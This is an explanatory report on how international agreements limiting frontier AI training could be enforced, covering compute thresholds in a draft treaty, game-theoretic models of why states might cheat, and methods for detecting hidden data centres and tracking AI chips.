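# Enforcing International AI Agreements: Speed, Consistency, Secrecy and Political Acceptance

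## What would an enforceable AI agreement consist of?

An international AI agreement commits states to limit how they, and the companies under their jurisdiction, build or use artificial intelligence. Most proposals concern general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots and software agents, which can write code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. They are meant to prevent harms ranging from cyberattacks and biological weapons to humans losing control of AI systems altogether. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides such agreements into three components: rules that the parties accept, institutions that apply the rules and penalise violations, and technical mechanisms, such as chip tracking and on-site inspection, for checking what the parties do. Without the other two components, the rules would only state what the parties intend to do.

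### Training, inference and compute

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a leading model has at least hundreds of billions of weights. Training sets the weights. The model processes an example, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and this repeats over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, the first stage of training (pre-training) takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses. Running the finished model, for example to plan a trip, is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and a developer who has published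 the weights cannot recall them.

Compute is the processing power that training and inference consume. Researchers give the size of a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. They give the capacity of a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. The research institute Epoch AI (2026), in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used...*, converts other chips by comparing their peak speed with the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The two units are easy to confuse. H100-equivalents measure a rate and FLOP measure a total, and the link between them is simple:

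FLOP in a run = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

A treaty would need to specify the numerical precision at which it measures chips, because the same warehouse of chips can count as larger or smaller depending on the convention. Epoch AI compares chips at 8-bit precision, where each number takes up less memory and the H100 runs about twice as fast as it does at 16-bit precision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed draft agreement so far, uses 16-bit precision.

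Proposed limits usually apply to large training runs because the largest runs have tended to produce the most capable models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to stop the race to superhuman AI. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research describes training compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for capability.

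The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also lists five practical advantages of regulating compute. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, requires it. Large clusters of chips are physically conspicuous. An authority can withhold chips from a developer, but it cannot withhold an algorithm that anyone can copy. Chips and operations can be counted. Supply is concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

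Timing also matters, because a limit on training applies before a dangerous model exists. Scher and colleagues point out that once someone has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments would also have to control inference, which requires more invasive measures.

Training compute has become a worse proxy for capability, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to models that compute for longer before answering, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger initial training runs. A limit on training FLOP does not restrict the extra computing at the time of use.

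### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose a state has accepted a cap on training and tells the other parties that a certain data centre is only running inference. Most chips that can run a model can also train one, so the other parties cannot verify this claim from the hardware alone.

Monitoring is the collection of information about the site. Inspectors might log what the chips do, record how much power they draw and measure the traffic between them. Verification is the use of that information to decide whether the claim of "only inference" is true. Large-scale training needs heavy communication between clusters of chips, so verifiers can compare the measurements with known patterns from permitted work. They can also re-run a sample of the logged jobs on hardware that both sides trust. If they decide that the claim is false, enforcement begins. The other parties might demand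 that the operator stop the run, have the power cut or impose sanctions, in the hope that the prospect of such responses deters other operators.

Writers do not always distinguish the three, and many say much more about the first two. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) defines verification as the ability to detect non-compliance. Ideally, verification would very probably detect a violation, and would do so before the violator gained a meaningful advantage. The paper leaves the response to a violation for future work, but detection without a response deters only a state that cares about its reputation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) deliberately assumes a similar situation, in which the great powers sign, none of them can halt another's AI development, and their main reason to comply is to protect their reputations.

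### What states could promise

The least ambitious promise is to report incidents. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such a promise doesn't restrict what developers train or sell. A party breaks it by not reporting an incident, and the others may never notice.

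Declaring large training runs goes further, because it gives other states information in advance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company renting out the chips would check for that notification before granting access. The rule would apply only to large runs at first, to spare smaller developers. Declarations create a list that other states can compare with what they observe, but they don't stop anyone from training a model.

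A cap on training is the first measure that requires states to give up something substantial. The parties choose a compute threshold, forbid training runs above it, and accept checks on any stock of chips large enough for such a run. Finke notes that the parties could later relax the agreement by raising the threshold, and that even a cap below the compute developers commonly use would not by itself pause AI progress, because training data and algorithms continue to improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the FLOP needed for a given capability fall to a third each year. If that trend continued, a developer still training at the same cap after three years would produce a model that would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start.

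States could also restrict deployment, meaning what anyone may do with a finished model. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. MIRI is more guarded, because many deployment policies would require monitoring every running copy of a model. It thinks this may be feasible if the weights sit in a small number of data centres and nobody steals them. States can easily make general promises about use. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of military AI, neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

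The most ambitious promise is to halt the development of more capable AI. Because better algorithms can make up for having fewer chips, a halt probably has to cover research as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how governments could check compliance with such a ban. The ban would cover research that advances frontier capabilities and perhaps research that would make inspection harder, such as methods for spreading one training run over many scattered sites.

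These promises are ordered by how much a state gives up, but the difficulty of checking them does not follow the same order. It is harder to show that a busy data centre is doing only permitted work than to show that it is switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort when monitoring leaves doubt. A state that wants to keep its chips running has to accept closer inspection, which is one reason a moderate agreement can be technically harder to implement than a drastic one.

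As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits frontier training.

### The most detailed draft

Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty in November 2025 to postpone artificial superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which they expect could take decades. They describe superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but the treaty text defines it more narrowly, as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that in advance, so they presume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the draft's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. An inspector would then have to establish only that someone exceeded a limit, without proving what the developer intended.

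The main limits are numerical.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed after a report and approval, under monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

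The ban would start well below the scale of current training runs. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, 500 times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the roughly 3×10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, to leave a margin for better algorithms. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, since many of the weights are public and can't be recalled, but could not train them much further.

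A developer planning a run in the monitored band would have to hand over all the training code, give supervised access to all the data, and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. The draft allows exceptions, such as for medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

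The limit of 16 H100-equivalents follows from the formula above. Sixteen H100s working at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore cross the reporting threshold unnoticed, but reaching the banned range would take impractically long. Sixteen of the chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. To stop an operator from dividing a large cluster on paper, Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they share a location or a fast connection, or if they work together on a job.

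At the other end of the scale, the largest data centre known to Epoch AI has the capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s and, on the same assumptions, could perform 10^24 operations in about 24 minutes. An inspector would learn almost nothing about compliance by counting the chips at such a site, so the draft provides for continuous checks on what the chips are doing. If those checks cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off.

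Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council would begin with the United States and China as its only members and could later admit others. Acting only by consensus, it would set policy and the budget and approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the thresholds. Its Director-General could change a threshold at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval, and either member could veto it. This arrangement reflects where the chips and the leading developers are. Under the Council's general voting rule, it would also let Washington or Beijing block an inspection of its own facilities. The remaining articles include deadlines, such as 120 days to declare chips and move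 them into monitored sites, and penalties that begin with diplomacy and sanctions and may extend to force.

This proposal comes from one group, Scher and colleagues, who call their numbers best guesses and write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They sketch a gradual, hypothetical route to it: a joint declaration by the two heads of state, then advance notice of major training runs, then negotiated limits. Many people who share some of their fears prefer other remedies, such as government licensing or a joint international project. The draft is still the best available test case because it is specific enough for others to find where it would fail.

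Whether an international AI agreement could be enforced depends on five conditions. First, the other parties must discover a violation while they can still do something about it. Second, the penalties must outweigh what a violator expects to gain. Third, the penalties must apply equally to powerful and weak violators. Fourth, checks on compliance must protect states' commercial and military secrets and cost no more than states are willing to pay, or states will refuse them. Fifth, the agreement must be acceptable to the leaders who would sign it, the legislatures that would ratify it, and the officials and companies that would carry it out.

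## Why would a state that signed an agreement cheat, and what would stop it?

A state can sincerely want an AI agreement and still have a reason to break it. Suppose two rivals promise to keep their training runs below a cap. If both comply, they are better off than in an unrestricted race, because neither has to fear what the other is building. But each would do better still by secretly training a stronger model while the other complied. And if a state suspects its rival of cheating, complying would only put it further behind. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

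If the two states faced this choice only once, both would cheat. In practice they deal with each other for years, and a state that cheats can lose the other's later cooperation. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of spy satellites. Each superpower could leave the other's satellites alone on the understanding that if either attacked, the other would retaliate in kind. Such a threat deters a state only if it cares enough about the future and the other side would discover the cheating soon enough.

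### How long can cheating go unnoticed?

The repeated prisoner's dilemma makes "soon enough" precise. Each quarter, a state receives a benefit of c while both sides show restraint, t while it cheats undetected, or d after the agreement has collapsed, where t > c > d. The other side discovers the cheating after L quarters, and both sides then race permanently. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a benefit next quarter is worth relative to the same benefit now. At δ = 0.9, a benefit one year away is worth about two thirds of an immediate one.

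A state that keeps its promise receives c every quarter, which adds up to:

c + δc + δ²c + … = c / (1 − δ)

A state that cheats receives t for L quarters and d in every quarter after that:

t(1 − δ^L) / (1 − δ) + dδ^L / (1 − δ)

Restraint holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives:

δ^L ≥ (t − c) / (t − d)

On the right, t − c is the extra benefit from each quarter of cheating, and t − d is how much the cheater's benefit falls when the cheating is discovered. The left side shrinks as L grows, so every set of payoffs has a longest detection time that still deters cheating.

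If t = 5, c = 3 and d = 1, in arbitrary units, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, detection must come within six quarters, because 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48. At δ = 0.8, it must come within three. The middle row of the table below shows this case, and the other rows vary how bad the collapse would be.

| Benefit per quarter after collapse (d) | Longest detection time at δ = 0.9 | Longest detection time at δ = 0.8 |
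|---|---|---|
| 2 (a mild loss) | 3 quarters | 1 quarter |
| 1 | 6 quarters | 3 quarters |
| 0 (a severe loss) | 8 quarters | 4 quarters |

The longer inspectors take to detect cheating, therefore, the harsher the consequences must be to deter it. Neither faster inspections nor harsher consequences will do much to deter a government that barely values the future.

Fearon derives the same condition in continuous time and defines the delay as the period in which the other state can neither detect the switch *nor respond to it*. L therefore has to include the weeks or months that governments spend arguing about the evidence. How long detection and response would take for AI is a separate, empirical question.

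The discount factor, δ, reflects more than patience. Fearon lists elections, unstable governments and unpredictable changes in an agreement's value among the reasons leaders discount the future. AI adds another, because a government that expects it to transform the balance of power within two years has little to lose from the agreement's collapse in year three. Even a patient government might therefore act as if δ were low.

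The calculation assumes that one observed violation ends cooperation forever, a punishment game theorists call a grim trigger. Carrying out that threat is in the punisher's interest, because once each side expects the other to race, neither gains by holding back. But a false alarm would also end cooperation. If inspectors had a 5% chance each quarter of wrongly concluding that someone had cheated, the agreement would last five years on average even if nobody ever cheated. A more forgiving punishment would let the agreement survive false alarms, but it would hurt a real cheater less, so inspectors would have to detect cheating sooner to deter it.

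### When the prize outlasts the punishment

The argument so far assumes that a cheater stops gaining once it is discovered, but in an AI race the gains might continue. By then the violator could have a model that speeds up its further research or gives it a military lead its rivals can't close. Fearon points out that conditional retaliation can fail whenever cheating changes the parties' future bargaining power, because the victim may no longer be able to retaliate effectively. The example is a civil war, where a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal may eliminate the opponents who would have punished it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) builds the same feature into a game between a leading and a following AI power. Each government decides at a public review date whether to pause or secretly advance, and nobody can undo or punish a breakout that comes too late to stop.

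To add this to the calculation, let q be the probability that the cheater wins a lasting advantage before anyone catches it, and W the value of that advantage per quarter. From quarter L onwards the cheater then receives W with probability q and d otherwise. Restraint holds if:

c ≥ t(1 − δ^L) + δ^L[(1 − q)d + qW]

With the earlier payoffs and W = 10, δ = 0.9 and L = 4, keeping the promise is worth 30 in total. Cheating with no chance of a lasting advantage is worth about 23.8, so a one-year detection time is enough to deter it. But each percentage point of q, the chance of a breakout, adds about 0.59 to the value of cheating, so a state that thinks a breakout unlikely would still cheat if it put the chance above about 11%.

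A six-quarter detection delay was just acceptable before, but with that delay a q of 3% is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Even if detection is instant, cheating is worthwhile once q exceeds 22%. Above that level, the agreement can be preserved only by making victory less likely. Early detection helps with this because it gives a violator less time to build a lead. Other states could also keep the ability to catch up, or the agreement could limit each side's chips so that nobody can break out quickly.

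### What if winning is also dangerous?

Setting W = 10 assumes that the winner can control what it has built. If q is 20%, cheating is worth about 35.6 and restraint 30, before counting any chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster. If a state values disaster at 0 per quarter, slightly worse than an ordinary race, the chance of disaster has to reach 42% before restraint becomes the better choice. If it values disaster at −90, a chance of just over 4% is enough, and above about 8% cheating would not pay even for a state that was certain to win. Whether cheating looks worthwhile therefore depends on how likely and how bad a government thinks the disaster would be.

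Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a similar result with a simpler model. They set the value of mutual restraint at 1 and the value of both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe at 0. An agreement is then stable if:

value of winning × (1 − probability of catastrophe) × probability that the first cheater wins < 1

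They suggest a value of 1.5 for winning and a 10% probability of catastrophe. The 1.5 reflects their view that states care somewhat about gaining power but mostly about keeping what they have. With those numbers, a state would need at least a 74% chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile. If winning is worth 2, the required chance drops to 56%. Their inequality also implies that above a certain risk of catastrophe, no chance of winning can justify cheating. They print that cutoff as 1 divided by the value of winning, but it should be 1 minus that fraction, which is one third when winning is worth 1.5.

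This is more reassuring than the 11% above mainly because Aarne and Petrie assume a much smaller prize, worth only 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. They acknowledge that the result is sensitive to this number and that their model is too optimistic in two ways. States would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI, so racing is less bad than the model assumes. And a cheater with a large lead could use part of it to work on safety, which lowers the risk that was supposed to deter it.

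In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a state's choice between racing and pausing likewise depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence and technological uncertainty. The subtitle gives the hopeful reading that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. But no treaty sets these quantities, and governments can hold very different beliefs about them.

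Many people who build AI warn of its dangers. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing development was "in everyone's interest". Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, cited by Aarne and Petrie, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more.

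American labs and policymakers also fear that slowing down would give China the lead, according to Axios. Many of the petition's signatories seem to have both fears, since they say that competitive pressure stops any single lab from slowing down. But the fear of falling behind is a reason not to slow down *alone*. A government would have reason to reject a mutual, well-monitored agreement on these grounds only if it doubted the monitoring or hoped to win the race.

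Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that rivals might accept limited monitoring, such as advance notice of large training runs, if neither expects a small lead to last. A leading state that expects a lasting monopoly has no reason to give such notice, because doing so would weaken the advantage it expects. Better verification wouldn't help, since that state objects to the restraint itself.

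Believing that AI is dangerous would not guarantee an agreement either. A government might think AI is very dangerous in its rival's hands but fairly safe in its own, which would give it a reason to race harder. The danger would deter cheating only if each government expected its own victory to end in disaster and believed that the other expected the same. A petition by employees is weak evidence of what Washington or Beijing expects.

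### Do states usually cheat on purpose?

All of these calculations treat a violation as a deliberate decision. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that this is usually wrong. They admit that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general, and offer as a working assumption that states tend to comply. Part of their reasoning is that governments don't have the staff to keep recalculating the costs and benefits of every treaty, so officials follow the existing rule unless someone persuades them to break it. They also point out that states spend years negotiating treaties, which would make little sense if they expected to ignore them.

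Chayes and Chayes trace most breaches to ambiguous wording, limits on what a government can do, and the time that large social or economic changes take. Capacity matters most when a treaty aims to change private behaviour. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only governments test them, but to cut pollution it has to pass laws, write regulations and police thousands of firms. Even governments with the will and the means to control exports can fail, as the United States and West Germany did when suppliers there sold to Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption, and most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to do so.

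On this view, the sensible response to a breach is to clarify the rule, help a state that can't comply and talk to one that seems unwilling. Punishment is expensive, hard to organise and often aimed at the wrong problem.

Many violations of an AI agreement could arise in the ways this school describes. Companies do most frontier training, so a government could sign in good faith and still miss a cluster of smuggled chips or a developer that underreports its runs. The rules would also be hard to word. For example, if a developer trains several models separately and merges them, it is unclear whether that counts as one run or several. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses some of these questions, for instance by counting linked clusters as one, but developers will think of arrangements that its drafters did not.

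In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states generally comply with their agreements, but deny that this shows punishment to be unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who cuts school orchestras' rehearsals by 75%, attends their concerts and hears no more mistakes than in a neighbouring district. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras have switched to easier music. States similarly avoid treaties they expect others to break, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that the treaties require little.

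Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. The first two US-Soviet agreements on strategic weapons required little departure, so neither superpower had much reason to cheat. The first froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, but the Americans were building none and the Soviets could finish those under construction. The second left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%.

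Deeper agreements need stronger punishments. In a model of two countries that cut tariffs, the threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The punishment must make the violator lose at least as much as it gained by cheating, but it doesn't have to match the offence or the harm to the victim.

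History offers some support for each side. Downs and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, an unusually ambitious limit on warships, which the signatories broke repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons each against a limit of 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. Unclear wording explains some of the disputes over naval bases, but it hardly explains ships that exceeded the weight limit. On the other side, the treaties at the end of the Cold War required deep cuts in missiles and warheads without provisions for punishing violators. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the treaties may have reflected a change of interests that had already happened. That is plausible, but it makes their theory harder to test, since one could explain away almost any deep and peaceful agreement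 in the same way.

The record on oil tankers is more informative because governments tried two different rules for the same problem. From 1954 to 1978 they limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. They then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Supporters of the managerial view credit the clearer, more visible rule. Downs and colleagues add that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, since inspectors can check a tank far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, and easy checks made the penalty credible. This is an encouraging precedent for AI rules about chips and data centres, which inspectors can count, rather than for rules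 about what developers do with them.

How much an AI agreement has to rely on punishment therefore depends on what it requires of states. A channel for reporting incidents requires little, so management may be enough. The draft treaty's training cap, set far below current training runs, would be among the deepest commitments states have ever made. Years of compliance with the reporting channel would be almost no evidence that states would respect the cap.

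Chayes and Chayes agree that security treaties need stricter compliance, but they show that even these treaties survive some violations. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The United States protested for years and tied the issue to future agreements, but never seriously considered withdrawing from the treaty. The Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The United States could be patient because one radar did not amount to a missile defence. Under an AI treaty, a single forbidden training run might do all the harm the treaty was meant to prevent, and years of talks would lengthen L. Management is still useful for late reports, miscounted chips and disputed definitions, but it is poorly suited to a hidden data centre.

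### Why a lasting agreement is harder to reach

The condition for restraint suggests that states should try to make an agreement last, because a longer future gives a cheater more to lose. Fearon agrees, but argues that before states can enforce an agreement, they have to choose one of the many they would accept, and they will disagree about which. If the deal will bind them for decades, each side has more reason to hold out for better terms.

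Fearon models the negotiation as a war of attrition. Two states prefer different deals, and both lose something each day until one accepts the other's choice. In one worked case, states that discount the future by 10% a year take a year on average to agree. Halving the discount rate doubles the average wait. The result depends partly on there being only two possible deals. If states can choose any compromise between the two and know each other's limits, theory predicts quick agreement, but if each state's limits are private, delays can still be long.

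The early Cold War fits this account fairly well. American officials said in the 1950s that they could not verify Soviet disarmament, and Moscow did refuse inspections on its territory. But Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was also holding out for better terms. He argued in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output forever, and that the United States should not give up this advantage without getting enough in return. Fearon takes this as evidence against Downs and colleagues, who explain shallow arms control by weak enforcement alone. If they were right, leaders should have been looking hard for better monitoring, but many American officials in the 1950s preferred to keep building weapons.

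A government that leads in AI could reason as Dulles did. Its rival would object to any cap that preserved that lead. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, people could keep using models that already exceed the cap, which would favour the countries whose companies had trained the best ones. In Fearon's model, a lopsided deal between equally powerful states is also harder to enforce than a balanced one, because the state with the worse terms has less to lose by cheating.

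Negotiators have some ways to ease the problem. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing state could offer concessions to a leader that would otherwise refuse to join. The concessions would have to be large enough to attract the leader but small enough that the trailing state still preferred the agreement to a race. Fearon's analysis also implies that states would settle sooner on a short agreement, such as a two-year cap with a date for renegotiation, because less depends on its terms. But a cheater has less to lose under a short agreement. Near the end of a two-year cap, threatening to cancel the rest would deter almost nobody, unless both sides expected to renew it.

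## Which violations can be detected?

The calculations above assume that other states eventually discover the cheating. Their chances of discovering it depend mostly on how much computing the violation needs and whether anyone already knows about the chips. Satellites can spot a large secret data centre, but not a copied model running on two servers in an office.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be supervised. Inspectors must therefore keep new chips from going anywhere unsupervised, find existing chips that nobody declared, and make sure that supervised chips do only permitted work. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as limits become stricter. Inspectors can check a chip they know about however low the limit is, but a small hidden site is much harder to find than a large one.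 If the search fails, inspectors see only the chips that states choose to declare.

### Finding undeclared data centres

AI chips turn their electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI recognises AI data centres in satellite images by this equipment, along with backup generators and electrical substations. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large chillers, although the building covers only about 2,000 square metres. That combination is unusual, since in the United States 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container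 with nothing distinctive on the outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided nobody tries to hide them, and that the odds of detection drop sharply below that size. The evidence for this cutoff is thin. It comes from a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis. It shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not that it is impossible at 5 MW. Intelligence agencies may do better than researchers using public images.

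Deliberate concealment would lower the odds of detection. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. They also think the whole subject has been studied too little.

What a violator could do with a site of a given size depends on the limit in the agreement. Like the earlier examples, the times below assume 8-bit precision and half the peak speed.

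| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Appearance if nobody hides it | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Conspicuous | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually recognisable | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Like a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 4 months | Over 300 years |

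The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, while two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban them only above 10^27. Satellites would detect violations of the higher limit fairly well, because a site small enough to escape notice would need years to reach it, unless many such sites worked together. They would help little with the lower limit, because a site one tenth of the detectable size could pass it in under two weeks. A low limit is therefore far harder to police, though it leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous.

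Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft treaty would leave undeclared. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts (kW) day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less power at night. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a nearly constant load, so a utility could identify such customers and send someone to inspect them. Utilities already do something similar. Canada's BC Hydro compared the power its lines delivered with the power its meters recorded to locate cannabis farms that were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that each farm used 20–40 kW. The company cut the annual theft by more than 80%.

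If an operator hides its clusters well enough to avoid suspicion, inspectors would have to choose buildings at random. Suppose they visit a share s of the places that could house a cluster, and the violator has k clusters. The chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − s)^k

Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could house a hidden 16-chip cluster, and that a violator would need about 130 clusters to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within two years. Inspectors would then have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster if they visited 2.3% of the sites, or about 2,600 a year. The US workplace safety agency, by comparison, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 13 clusters, which raises the number of visits to about 24,000 a year. A single cluster can reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two years. By the same formula, inspectors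 would have to visit 95% of the sites, or more than 110,000 a year, which would make the limit almost impossible to enforce in this way.

For these figures, Parshall assumes that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the cluster. Parshall also considers only power from the public grid and assumes that utilities' data are trustworthy. The American government could get trustworthy data from utilities at home. But it has no reason to trust records from a Chinese state utility, and China has no reason to trust American records, unless the agreement lets each side install its own meters. Grid monitoring therefore seems more useful to a government policing its own companies than to rivals checking each other.

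### Following the chips

Because small sites are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings. Developers can increasingly spread a training run over many sites, so the size of any one building is a weaker clue to the size of the run than it used to be, but developers still need the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point to two bottlenecks besides TSMC's dominance in making the chips: only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

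An authority could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre, where inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none left. Future chips might also report their own location in a signed technical record, called an attestation. Servers in known places would send the chip a signal and time its reply, which shows the farthest away the chip could be. The record is only as reliable as the chip's protection against tampering.

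Koopmanschap and Barten consider new chips a manageable problem, since governments could stop production at any factory they couldn't monitor. Existing chips are a harder problem. Using data from Epoch AI, they report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. But Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for large facilities. Its open directory, *AI Data Centers*, covered 75 sites in August 2026. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI explains that sites below 100 MW are often too obscure to appear in news reports or databases.

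Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner. They guess that about a million would remain, which puts a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That is about the size of an error that Epoch AI's researchers found in their own data in April 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, they had overstated the category of miscellaneous owners by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total. (This also implies that the 20.2 million are H100-equivalents rather than individual chips.) Inspectors with access to sales records would do better than outside researchers, but they would start with similarly muddled ownership data.

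Smuggling provides a real-world test of chip tracking, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing capacity. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a range larger than the capacity of the biggest known data centre. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000, and the total depends on what share of smuggling becomes public, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%. A second estimate, based on how many dealers sell restricted chips in China and how many each sells, gave a similar result.

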